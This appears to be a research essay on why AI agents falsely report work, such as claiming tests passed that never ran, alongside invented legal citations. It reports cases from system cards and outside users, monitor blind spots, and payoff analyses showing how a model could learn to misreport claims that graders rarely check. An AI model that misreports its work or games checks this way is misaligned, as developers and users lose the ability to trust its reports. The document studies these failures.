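| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | Real traffic | 7.7% |
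| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Real traffic | 1.6% |

OpenAI changed the monitor, the definition and the conversations between measurements, so the table does not show a reliable trend. The first row is hardly comparable with the others. The last two rows come from the same document and are the safest pair to compare, and there the rate fell by almost four-fifths from one version to the next. But GPT-5.1's rate was far above gpt-5-thinking's a few months earlier, which does not look like a steady decline even allowing for changes in the measurement.

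The measured rate of deception also depends on which conversations are tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 5.4% of the time on prompts representative of traffic that had previously led ChatGPT models to deceive, more than three times its rate in real traffic. A tester who looked for such behavior, as Transluce did, would find more of it than an average user.

No published figures split these totals into invented sources and invented actions, so OpenAI's rates can't show whether the two kinds of fabrication rise and fall together. The rates also cover only reasoning models. OpenAI noted that models without a readable chain of thought may deceive in similar ways but are much harder to study, so a low count for chat models might only reflect the difficulty of detecting deception in them.

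### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes another method. OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. A monitor then labelled these replies. This allows a developer to estimate how a model will behave with real users before releasing it.

GPT-5.5 had higher rates of deception than its predecessor in some categories and lower rates in others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected that removing the identifying details had caused false positives in that category, perhaps more for one model than the other, and planned to investigate. It also had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite replies from that model's own traffic. The rates differed from those in the original conversations even though the model was the same, and OpenAI concluded that its estimates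 were probably biased to a meaningful extent.

OpenAI did something similar with recorded sessions of its own staff using coding agents. Coding agents change files and contact other systems, so OpenAI built a simulator to return realistic tool results. When another model had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

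GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, almost always at low severity. One of the significant increases was in acting as though existing work was its own. This resembles fabricating an action, except that somebody had done the work. A developer who reads the model's report will find the code in place and may never notice that the model took false credit for it.

OpenAI also tested how well its monitor caught kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. It deleted one category at a time from the instructions and had the monitor rate real examples of that category again. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious examples at least 2 on a scale that goes up to 4. But it rated fewer than half of them 3 or above, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. Reviewers would therefore often not have read transcripts containing a kind of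 false report that the instructions didn't yet describe. The test is less relevant to invented test runs, which OpenAI has known about since 2025 and can describe to a monitor.

### Anthropic's 886 sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June 2026, draws on a sample of 886 of its employees' day-to-day uses of a nearly final version. Anthropic wanted examples of the model falling short of competent human researchers, to support its judgement that the model could not replace them.

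Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would raise colleagues' eyebrows. It then grouped the problems into clusters and gave an example for each of five clusters.

| Cluster | Uses out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
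| Reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Working around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Inventing key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Each example also has one or more labels for six recurring failure patterns. Two of them concern fabrication directly. Anthropic's "fabrication" label covers inventing details the model never observed, and its "skipped cheap verification" label covers stating as fact a guess that would have been easy to check. The other four patterns are getting around a safeguard, taking a reckless action based on unverified information, repeating a mistake after a correction, and forgetting a key instruction. Anthropic uses "fabrication" quite narrowly, and its example of a false report of finished work doesn't have that label.

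In the example for the second cluster, an employee had Claude change a program that produced revenue reports and asked it to rebuild the report. Claude checked the program's structure, data types and list of permitted operations, all with offline checks, which examine a program without running it. Claude was also supposed to run the program to see whether it worked. It never did, but it told the employee that the change was "verified end-to-end". The employee ran the program straight away and got an error.

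When the employee sent the error message, Claude acknowledged that it had based the claim only on the offline checks, and that an actual run would have caught the fault. Unlike o3 in the transcripts, Claude had the tool it needed and had done some real checking, but it misstated how far the checking went. That kind of false statement is harder to catch than a claim to own a laptop, because a reader who skims the log will see checks running and passing.

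In another case, Claude was helping an employee look for bugs in a feature that stores login credentials. It opened a test session to find out whether two credentials with the same name could be confused, but did nothing in it. Its written findings stated as fact that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's credentials. The employee doubted that anyone had proof. Claude checked, found that the session contained "zero events", and conceded that its wording implied an observation when "we never looked".

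Both of these cases ended with an admission, whereas o3, when challenged, told a story about a clipboard. That may reflect better training, but Anthropic chose the cases partly because they were easy to understand, which favors cases with a clear admission. The difference may also come from the evidence available, since Claude could look up the empty session and o3 had no log to consult. An admission may not accurately explain what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a complaint, much as o3 wrote its excuses.

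An unofficial summary, *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), argues that in many of the mistakes the model knew it was doing wrong and went ahead anyway. This fits one example, in which Claude noted that it should not capture the screen of an employee in a video meeting and then used its screenshot tool anyway. But the excerpts from the two false reports contain a false statement and a later correction, with no earlier text in which Claude acknowledged that the test was missing.

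False reports can also pass from one agent to another. While investigating a faulty software release, Claude listed an alert among the release's effects, a claim it had taken from a subagent, a separate copy of Claude assigned part of the work. When the employee asked whether that was right, Claude checked the times and found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release. In the same investigation, Claude had at first put the number of affected requests at 37,000 to 54,000, when the true figure was about a million. Anthropic placed this case in the first cluster, unverified guesses stated as fact.

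The rate of 16 false reports of finished work in 886 uses is more meaningful than Transluce's 71 transcripts, because nobody wrote the requests to provoke the behaviour. It is still probably too low, because Claude searched the transcripts with prompts aimed at clear or embarrassing mistakes, and Anthropic did not estimate how many others Claude missed.

One of the sessions that Anthropic chose as typical suggests that milder versions are common. Claude translated a set of safety prompts for an engineer and prepared the change for review. The *Mythos 5 Failure Log* notes that Claude described the change as "verified by tonight's run", although it had edited the code after that run. Anthropic considered the session largely successful. A search for mistakes that would surprise colleagues could easily miss such a claim, which was true of an earlier version of the code.

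### Reports from outside the developers

AI Digest runs the AI Village, an experiment in which agents work together on open-ended goals. Its *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what happened when the agents could write to strangers. Their goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent built a tool that tells people which benefits they may be eligible for, and the others began promoting it by email. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists.

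Most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or, as AI Digest puts it, possibly lies, "depending on what you think counts". The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. An invented address is more like an invented case citation than an invented test run. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. AI Digest ran the experiment itself, so its account is firmer evidence than a complaint from an anonymous user, but it covers only a handful of models in one unusual setting.

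The reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are much less certain. In late spring 2026, users complained that Claude Opus 4.8 was inventing tool results. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a guide by an independent developer, collects several of these complaints from the project's public bug tracker but cites no confirmation from Anthropic. The Mythos 5 review concerns a different model, so it does not confirm them either, though it does show that Anthropic's own staff had received false reports of finished work.

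According to the guide, the trouble often starts when Claude Code runs several tool calls at once. If one call fails, the harness cancels the others and returns empty results or cancellation notices for them. Opus 4.8 then sometimes writes the output it expected. In one report it also invented an instruction from the user, and in another it began describing results before the tools had finished.

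Suppose the developer of the law firm's program for calculating filing deadlines asks the agent to run the test suite and check a remote server, and the agent starts both at once. The connection to the server fails, so the harness cancels the tests. The agent nevertheless reports that all 48 tests passed. The log records the cancellation, but the developer, who sees a test command followed by a confident summary, has no particular reason to open it.

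The guide advises users to distrust any result the model describes after a cancellation notice, and to run the command again by itself. This is sensible even if the reports aren't typical. The guide's account of how common the problem is deserves more caution, because its author sells a handbook of 130 cases in which Claude Code or its subagents claimed successes that had not happened. The numbers in the guide are reactions from visitors to the bug tracker, 15 on the report with the invented instruction and 11 on the one about unfinished tasks. They measure interest in a report and can't be used to calculate how often the problem occurs.

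Users also reported that the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they switched back to the previous model, Opus 4.7. If the harness cancelled calls in the same way for both models, then the empty results were not enough to cause the fabrication, and something about Opus 4.8 made it more likely to fill them in. But the users had not run a controlled comparison. They switched models in the middle of their work, often after a bad session, and the next session might have had fewer cancelled calls anyway.

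## The view that it is one failure: filling a gap with a plausible guess

When a harness cancels a tool call, the agent has no result to report. Claude Code users complained that Opus 4.8 wrote the output it expected in these cases. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for rulings that did not exist, it invented them. It is natural to see these as one failure, because each time the model lacked something whose form was obvious and filled the gap with a plausible guess.

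The most developed theory behind this view comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, and their co-authors. They explain why pretraining leads a model to guess at all, and why the way models are scored keeps post-training from stopping it. They set out to explain false facts such as wrong birthdays, not agents' reports on their own work, so applying the theory to an invented test run requires extending it.

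### Recognising a false statement and writing one

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) begins with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind, with a person, a place and a day, will nearly always write false ones. Pretraining optimises a model to predict the next word, as the keyboard does, and developers then use the model to write whole sentences.

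Kalai and colleagues made the point precise in 2025 by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task, in which a program has to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in the test come from the training distribution, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

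error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak version of this, namely that statements above the cut-off make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training text.

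The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a statement separately. The model accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing as to the errors in judging. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration, which requires the model to produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. There are too few true ones to make up that output, so most of it is false.

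A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges the validity of 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19.5% of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because the training text is full of answers. Pretraining discourages poor calibration, because if a model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling them would improve its training score. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies more strongly to a base model than to the ChatGPT that Schwartz used.

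### Facts that appear only once

Judging whether a statement is true is hardest when no pattern separates true statements from false ones. To estimate how often a model will meet such a case, Kalai and Vempala borrowed a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains ten sentences about birthdays, eight giving Einstein's and two giving the birthdays of two other people, once each. If one sentence is removed, the remaining nine still contain its fact only if it was about Einstein. About two in ten new sentences of this kind should therefore give a birthday the model has never seen. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, here two in ten, is called the singleton rate.

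If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. The full bound in the 2025 paper is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The result holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about one percentage point between them, leaving a floor of roughly 19% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only a million examples, the floor drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the estimate isn't needlessly pessimistic.

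The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next. Most countries' capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

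### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess can only help on such a test, however unlikely it is to be right, which is also why students bluff on written exams. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

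"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine score answers as simply right or wrong. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a broken fix. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

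They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, but its formula yields 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A guess made with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

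| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, scoring them both on ordinary accuracy and with a point deducted for each error. They also tested each model with a safeguard: answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that measure would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42. When each error lost a point, every model scored higher with the safeguard, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

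Another of their results is more direct evidence that scoring affects guessing. Asked the questions in the usual way, GPT-5-mini again declined 63.2% of them, against 2.6% for o4-mini. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5%. Its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy (21.8% against 20.2%). The model was the same both times, so the change came from the instructions alone. This shows that a model can withhold guesses and will stop doing so when the stated rules reward guessing, but it doesn't prove that scores during development caused models to guess in the first place.

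### Applying the theory to case law

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without letting them search the web. All three gave a specific title and year, and all were wrong. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. Kalai received it from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. These are fabricated citations like those in *Mata*, and legal citations also have a predictable format and unpredictable details. Proponents of the one-failure view would add that most court decisions get few mentions outside legal databases, so the singleton rate for case law should be high and models should invent a lot of it.

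That last step is the weakest. Kalai and Vempala mention the penalty in *Mata*, but they expect few singletons among references. Authors want people to notice their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, an institution's web page and several indexes. They conclude that inventing publication titles is not statistically necessary. The *Nature* version makes the same argument about books and articles and attributes the invented ones to poor models. A neural network has to store an enormous amount in a limited number of weights, and it is a less reliable record of titles than a simple database.

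Court decisions may differ, because a routine ruling has no author trying to publicise it and much of the text about it is behind the paywalls of commercial services. Settling this would require measuring how often decisions appear in training data. But lawyers mostly want rulings that later courts have followed, and those should appear repeatedly. For those rulings, the theory's explanation is that the case was in the training data but the model failed to retain it. Larger models or better storage could close that gap, but not one caused by a fact missing from the training text.

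The scoring argument applies more easily to case law. Schwartz wanted rulings to support a proposition that may have had little or no support, and a good answer would have been that there were none. If graders prefer answers that cite cases and don't look the cases up, training will favour the invented list.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested something close to this with 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific papers and medical literature. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. The test covered twelve versions of freely downloadable models, from base models through successive stages of post-training. The overall fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The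 gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points, and the pattern held in all three fields. A control prompt that asked for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so the request for citations mattered in itself.

So the models changed a great deal during post-training, in the direction one would expect from the scoring argument. Naboulsi also trained a program to rank answers by surface features of their citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they cited more. A grader who counted sources without checking them would do the same. But citing more also gave the post-trained models more chances to invent a source, and Naboulsi grants that simple obedience to the request could explain the results. Nobody varied the reward during training, so the study can't show that the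 reward caused the fabrication. It also covers fairly small models, and one person labelled the answers used to validate the automatic judge.

### Applying it to "I ran the tests"

The same description easily fits an invented test run. Programmers often write sentences like "ran the suite, all tests pass", which follow a pattern as strict as a legal citation's. When a model writes its final report, such a sentence is a likely continuation whether or not the tests ran. Willison explained ChatGPT's "double-checking" in much this way in 2023.

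Lin and colleagues group all such behaviour as agent hallucinations, which they define as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfident behaviour. One of their five types is "execution hallucinations", where execution is the step at which an agent turns its plan into an action, usually a tool call. A claim to have run a test that never ran is a fictitious operation in the ordinary sense of the words, but it fits the execution type less neatly because the false statement comes in the report, after the agent should have acted.

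But the heading covers more than one cause. Lin and colleagues list eighteen, and they say that agent hallucinations are not "linguistic errors", that their causes are considerably more complex than those of a chat model's mistakes, and that an early false step can spread through later ones.

The singleton argument doesn't carry over to an agent's claims about its own actions. It concerns facts that training text mentions too rarely for a model to learn. Whether the agent ran the tests five minutes ago isn't in the training text, but the model doesn't need to have learned it, because the record is in its context. Kalai and Vempala discuss the nearest equivalent, in which a model summarises or translates a document and adds things the document doesn't contain. They see no clear statistical reason why this must happen, since someone could check the output against the source and discard whatever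 fails. Someone could check an agent's report against its log in the same way.

The gap is real in one situation, when the harness cancels the tests and neither the training text nor the log shows how many would have passed. If the model then reports that 46 out of 48 passed, that number can be a guess, just as a stranger's birthday would be. But the claim to have run the tests does not fill a gap, because the cancellation notice shows that they did not run.

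A false report could instead be a failure of reading. The 2025 paper covers answers that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK, and attributes them to a model poorly suited to the task. An agent with hours of tool output in its context might lose track in a similar way. But misreading alone should produce mistakes in both directions, including agents that report failures when everything passed and agents that deny having run tests they did run. If false reports of success greatly outnumber false reports of failure, something besides misreading is contributing, perhaps the scoring or the training text, in which people announce success more often than failure.

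The scoring argument also applies to false claims about actions, but only if the grader reads the model's report and believes it. SWE-bench runs tests on the finished code and does not score what the model says about it. Scoring of that kind gives an agent a reason to submit a doubtful fix instead of giving up, but no reason to claim that it checked the fix.

The penalty that works for birthdays also works less well here. Suppose the harness has cancelled the tests on the law firm's deadline program, and the agent's edit was so small that the chance of all 48 passing is 80%. The grader later runs the tests itself and takes 3 points off for a wrong report. Reporting that all 48 passed still earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while admitting that the tests never ran earns 0. The penalty discourages reporting a wrong result, but the fault here is claiming a test run that never happened,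 even if the code would have passed.

A grader who reads the log can fix this, because a false claim to have run the tests is then certain to lose 3 points. An invented court case doesn't need the same adjustment. Made-up parties, volume and page numbers have almost no chance of all matching a real ruling, so any grader who looks the case up will penalize it. The claim that the two are one failure is easiest to defend if it means that graders reward both when they don't check.

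### Objections and the replies to them

Several writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper encourages that reading. Kalai and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be badly calibrated, as the bound requires. They claim only that errors are unavoidable in a base model that predicts text well. The reply is convincing, but because post-training can break calibration and often does, their account relies heavily on the scoring argument.

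Another objection is that better models with web search will know the answers. Kalai and colleagues reply in OpenAI's article that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can find. When a search finds nothing, scoring answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess. This explanation fits the legal research tools that search real case law and still hallucinate. It is less persuasive for agents, because they can almost always tell whether a test ran, usually without searching.

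The most serious criticism here is Naboulsi's, that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so by comparing questions about obscure real sources with questions that have no correct source. A model with no memory of the source can't give a true citation in either case, though the honest answer differs between them. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most where the incentive to guess was strongest. Fabrication rose throughout, but not most in those cases, even after three more model versions brought the total to fifteen. The criticism therefore stands, but the experiment doesn't show which cause matters more.

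Kalai and colleagues concede that their remedy has a weakness. Users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test that states the threshold in every question is unlike normal use. A model might learn to be careful when the question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

Their theory also has to explain why OpenAI itself released a GPT-5-mini that declines most SimpleQA questions and scores lower than its predecessor, if accuracy tables push developers so strongly towards guessing. Evidently a developer can accept a lower score. Kalai and colleagues would answer that this took a deliberate choice against the usual measures, and they agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The pressure from scoring is real, but it is one influence on a model among several, and a model's fabrication rate can't be inferred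 from how a benchmark awards points.

### What should follow if the view is right

The view fits best if models mostly fabricate when they lack access to the truth. Signs that a model internally registers doubt would not refute it. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. The scoring argument goes further and depends on the model being unsure and answering anyway. Frequent fabrication when the context plainly states what happened would be harder for the view to explain, because there would be no gap to fill.

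Training a model to reason should help when it can work out the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling the word out. Reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday, so the model should keep inventing facts of that kind unless it also learns to abstain. Such training should affect invented actions in the same way as invented citations.

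The clearest test of this view is to train a model against one kind of fabrication and see whether the other kind also declines. Suppose developers reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know a birthday or a court case. If both kinds come from a general readiness to guess, the model should also become more willing to admit that it never ran its tests, even though nobody trained it on test reports. If it learns to say "I don't know" about case law but keeps inventing test runs at the old rate, a general habit of guessing doesn't explain both.

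## The view that it is a new failure: learned misreporting of work

Guessing explains an invented court case better than it explains an agent that reports a test run when the log in its context shows none. Some people conclude that the false report has a separate cause. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and a grader that reads only the final report gives "all tests pass" a good score whether or not the tests ran, so training makes such reports more common. On this view, a model can misreport its work even when it has all the information it needs.

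Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) made an early version of the argument in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a post on his AI newsletter. He thinks the methods used to train chat models made them behave roughly well, which was enough for conversation. But reasoning agents trained with full reinforcement learning, he writes, will "very often use their new capabilities to reward hack" when they get the chance. In one of his examples, a user was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, and within eight seconds o3 claimed to have made several phone calls to confirm details about a branch of the coffee chain Blue Bottle. It had invented the details and could not have made the calls.

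### Four explanations for o3's laptop

Transluce, the lab that found o3 claiming to own a laptop, could study the model only from outside, so it offered its explanations as hypotheses.

One explanation is that graders could not see how o3 reached its answers. A program that compares a final number with the correct one can't detect whether any code ran, and neither can a language model that rates the reply by reading it. The model therefore isn't penalized for falsely writing "I checked this with SymPy", and it may score higher if the sentence reassures the grader. Transluce also suggested, in a thread reprinted in Mowshowitz's review *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025), that rewarding only correct outcomes may encourage blind guessing, and that simulating a code tool may improve accuracy on some training tasks. A model without Python can write out a program and work through what it would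 print, which is a sensible way to do arithmetic, but readers are misled if the simulation appears in an answer and they take it for a real run.

Another explanation is pressure to agree with the user. The people who grade replies tend to like agreement. A user who asks o3 which program it used assumes that it used one, so the agreeable answer is to name a program. This pressure explains the first false claim better than it explains o3's defense of it. An agreeable model would have given way when the user pointed out that the number it had called prime was divisible by 3, but o3 blamed a clipboard. Early users quoted in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* also complained that o3 stubbornly argued with them about its inventions.

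Transluce also pointed out that OpenAI trained o3 to use tools such as Python, but the version Transluce tested had none. In training, "I ran this in Python" would often have been true. Without Python, the model may keep writing the sentence because it usually belongs in that kind of answer, even if no grader ever rewarded a falsehood. But this can't explain the phone calls o3 claimed to have made about oatmeal, because ChatGPT gave it no way to make calls. It also doesn't explain why Claude, which had the tool it needed, told an Anthropic employee that it had verified a change end to end.

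The remaining explanation is that ChatGPT removes a reasoning model's chain of thought from the conversation before the user's next message. When the user asks how o3 chose a number, o3 can't see its own working, and the honest answer would be that it doesn't know. This fits the guessing account well, because the model lacks the information it needs. But the removal can only affect later replies. Daniel Johnson, who worked on the Transluce investigation, reported that in some cases the summary of o3's reasoning showed a plan to tell the truth, and the answer that followed made something up. The removal can't explain those cases, because the plan came just before the answer. They are also awkward for the learned-misreporting view, because the summaries showed no plan to deceive.

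Only the explanations about grading and agreement involve training that rewards false claims. Missing tools and missing reasoning are faults in how OpenAI set the model up, and they could produce false reports even if training had never rewarded them. The case for calling this a separate failure therefore depends mostly on the grading.

### What a false report earns

Suppose the agent that looks after the law firm's deadline program finds that the test suite won't start, and it has to write its final report. An honest "I could not run it" earns 0.2 points, because the grader gives a little credit for candour. A false "all 48 tests passed" earns 1 point if the grader takes it on trust, and −k if the grader opens the log and finds no test run. If the grader checks a share c of reports, the false claim earns on average

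(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−k) = 1 − c(1 + k)

which is more than 0.2 whenever c is below 0.8/(1 + k). With k = 1, the false claim pays unless the grader checks at least 40% of reports.

| Penalty k | False claim earns, 10% checked | False claim earns, 40% checked | Share of checks needed to remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 10% |

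The numbers are illustrative, since developers seldom publish how their graders score a report or how often they open the log. But they show how easily training can create the failure. In this example, a grader that never deducts points has to check four reports in five before honest reports score as well on average as false ones, and graders that read only the closing summary check none.

People who see fabrication as one failure will recognise the formula. If the honest report earns 0, as "I don't know" does in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, and k equals their penalty of t/(1 − t), then the false claim scores better on average when its chance of escaping a check is greater than t. In the same way, a guess scores better than "I don't know" when its chance of being right is greater than t. One could reasonably call both bluffing, since both are confident statements that earn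 points because the grader can't tell them from good ones or doesn't try to.

The reply is that in the second case the model is misreporting its own work. A model can get better at guessing a birthday by learning more, because the answer is an outside fact. When it falsely reports its work, the relevant fact is already in its context, and learning more won't make the claim true. Whether the claim escapes a check depends on the grader. So a better-informed model should guess wrongly less often, but it could go on misreporting at the same rate, or at a higher one if it became better at predicting which claims graders check.

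That last possibility matters because an average checking rate can mislead. Suppose half of all claims concern tests, which the grader always checks, and half concern files the agent says it has read, which the grader never checks. The grader checks 50% overall, above the 40% needed when k = 1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of claim apart would earn 0 on average by making false ones and would do better by admitting failure, but one that can tell them apart earns a full point every time it falsely claims to have read a file. Mowshowitz makes this argument about reward hacking in general. He thinks penalising the hacks developers can identify trains a model to find ones they can't, so the problem gets harder to see and seems to go away.

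OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives some reason to take this view seriously. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for passages in a chain of thought about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It found that such passages became slightly more common during training, though this varied by dataset. Thinking about a grader does not mean deceiving it, and a model may do so simply to work out what the task requires. But a model would need to think about its grader in order to misreport selectively.

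### Paying a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built an incentive of this kind into training. Their model sees a Python function and answers either that it is buggy, giving an input on which it fails, or that it is correct. A program can confirm that an input exposes a bug, but no number of tests can prove a function correct, so the answer "correct" gets a fixed reward b without being checked. If the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always gets b. The honest answer gets a reward r only if the input exposes the bug, which the model manages with probability p. Training should therefore favor bluffing when p × r is less than b.

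One of the models tested, a coding model with three billion parameters, gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of attempts before this training. For that model, p × r exceeds b only if an exposed bug earns more than about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven conditions, covering two coding models, a set of logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. On the logic puzzles, runs with p × r below b ended in bluffing unless the model got better at the honest task quickly enough during training.

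The improvement mattered a good deal. With p × r at 95% of b, four training runs on the puzzles dipped towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. In four comparison runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, so getting better at the task earned nothing. Honesty collapsed in all four. An honest attempt competes with a bluff only if it often succeeds, so false reports should cluster on tasks that are very hard or impossible. That fits a complaint from a reader of *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, who spent 90 minutes with a model that kept inventing buttons and documentation before learning that the task was impossible.

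Too large a reward for honesty can also make reports less accurate. When p × r was three times b, the two coding models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, because they had learned to report bugs too readily. Similarly, an agent rewarded too heavily for saying "I could not run it" might stop running tests it could have run.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn a fairly honest model into one that bluffs, because of the rewards alone. After honesty collapsed on one set of puzzles, a linear probe (a simple program that reads an answer from a model's internal activations) could still recover the truth, so the model had not become confused about the puzzles. But the bluffs were verdicts on programs and puzzles, not claims about the model's own actions. Bottman and Oblomkov also apply the same inequality to a model rewarded for saying "I don't know",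 with an unnecessary "I don't know" in place of the bluff. That gives some support to the view that both kinds of fabrication result from how models are scored.

### From cheating on tests to false reports

The view also needs evidence that models carry the habit from training into their reports. The most direct evidence is in an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini during reinforcement learning. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the tests meant to check its code, and the other was an ordinary baseline. The rate of deceptive claims about using tools, the behaviour that Transluce had found in o3, rose over training in the version that cheated and fell in the baseline.

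The baseline model also went through reinforcement learning, but its rate of false claims fell. This suggests that the cheating, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led to the false claims. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, however. The spread to other kinds of misbehaviour was also narrow, since every model scored 0% on the paper's main test for broader misbehaviour.

Other studies support the first step, in which cheating learned on one task turns up on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on tasks they could cheat on, and the models also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. The cheating usually began when the models' real performance stopped improving or started to fall, as the payoff argument predicts.

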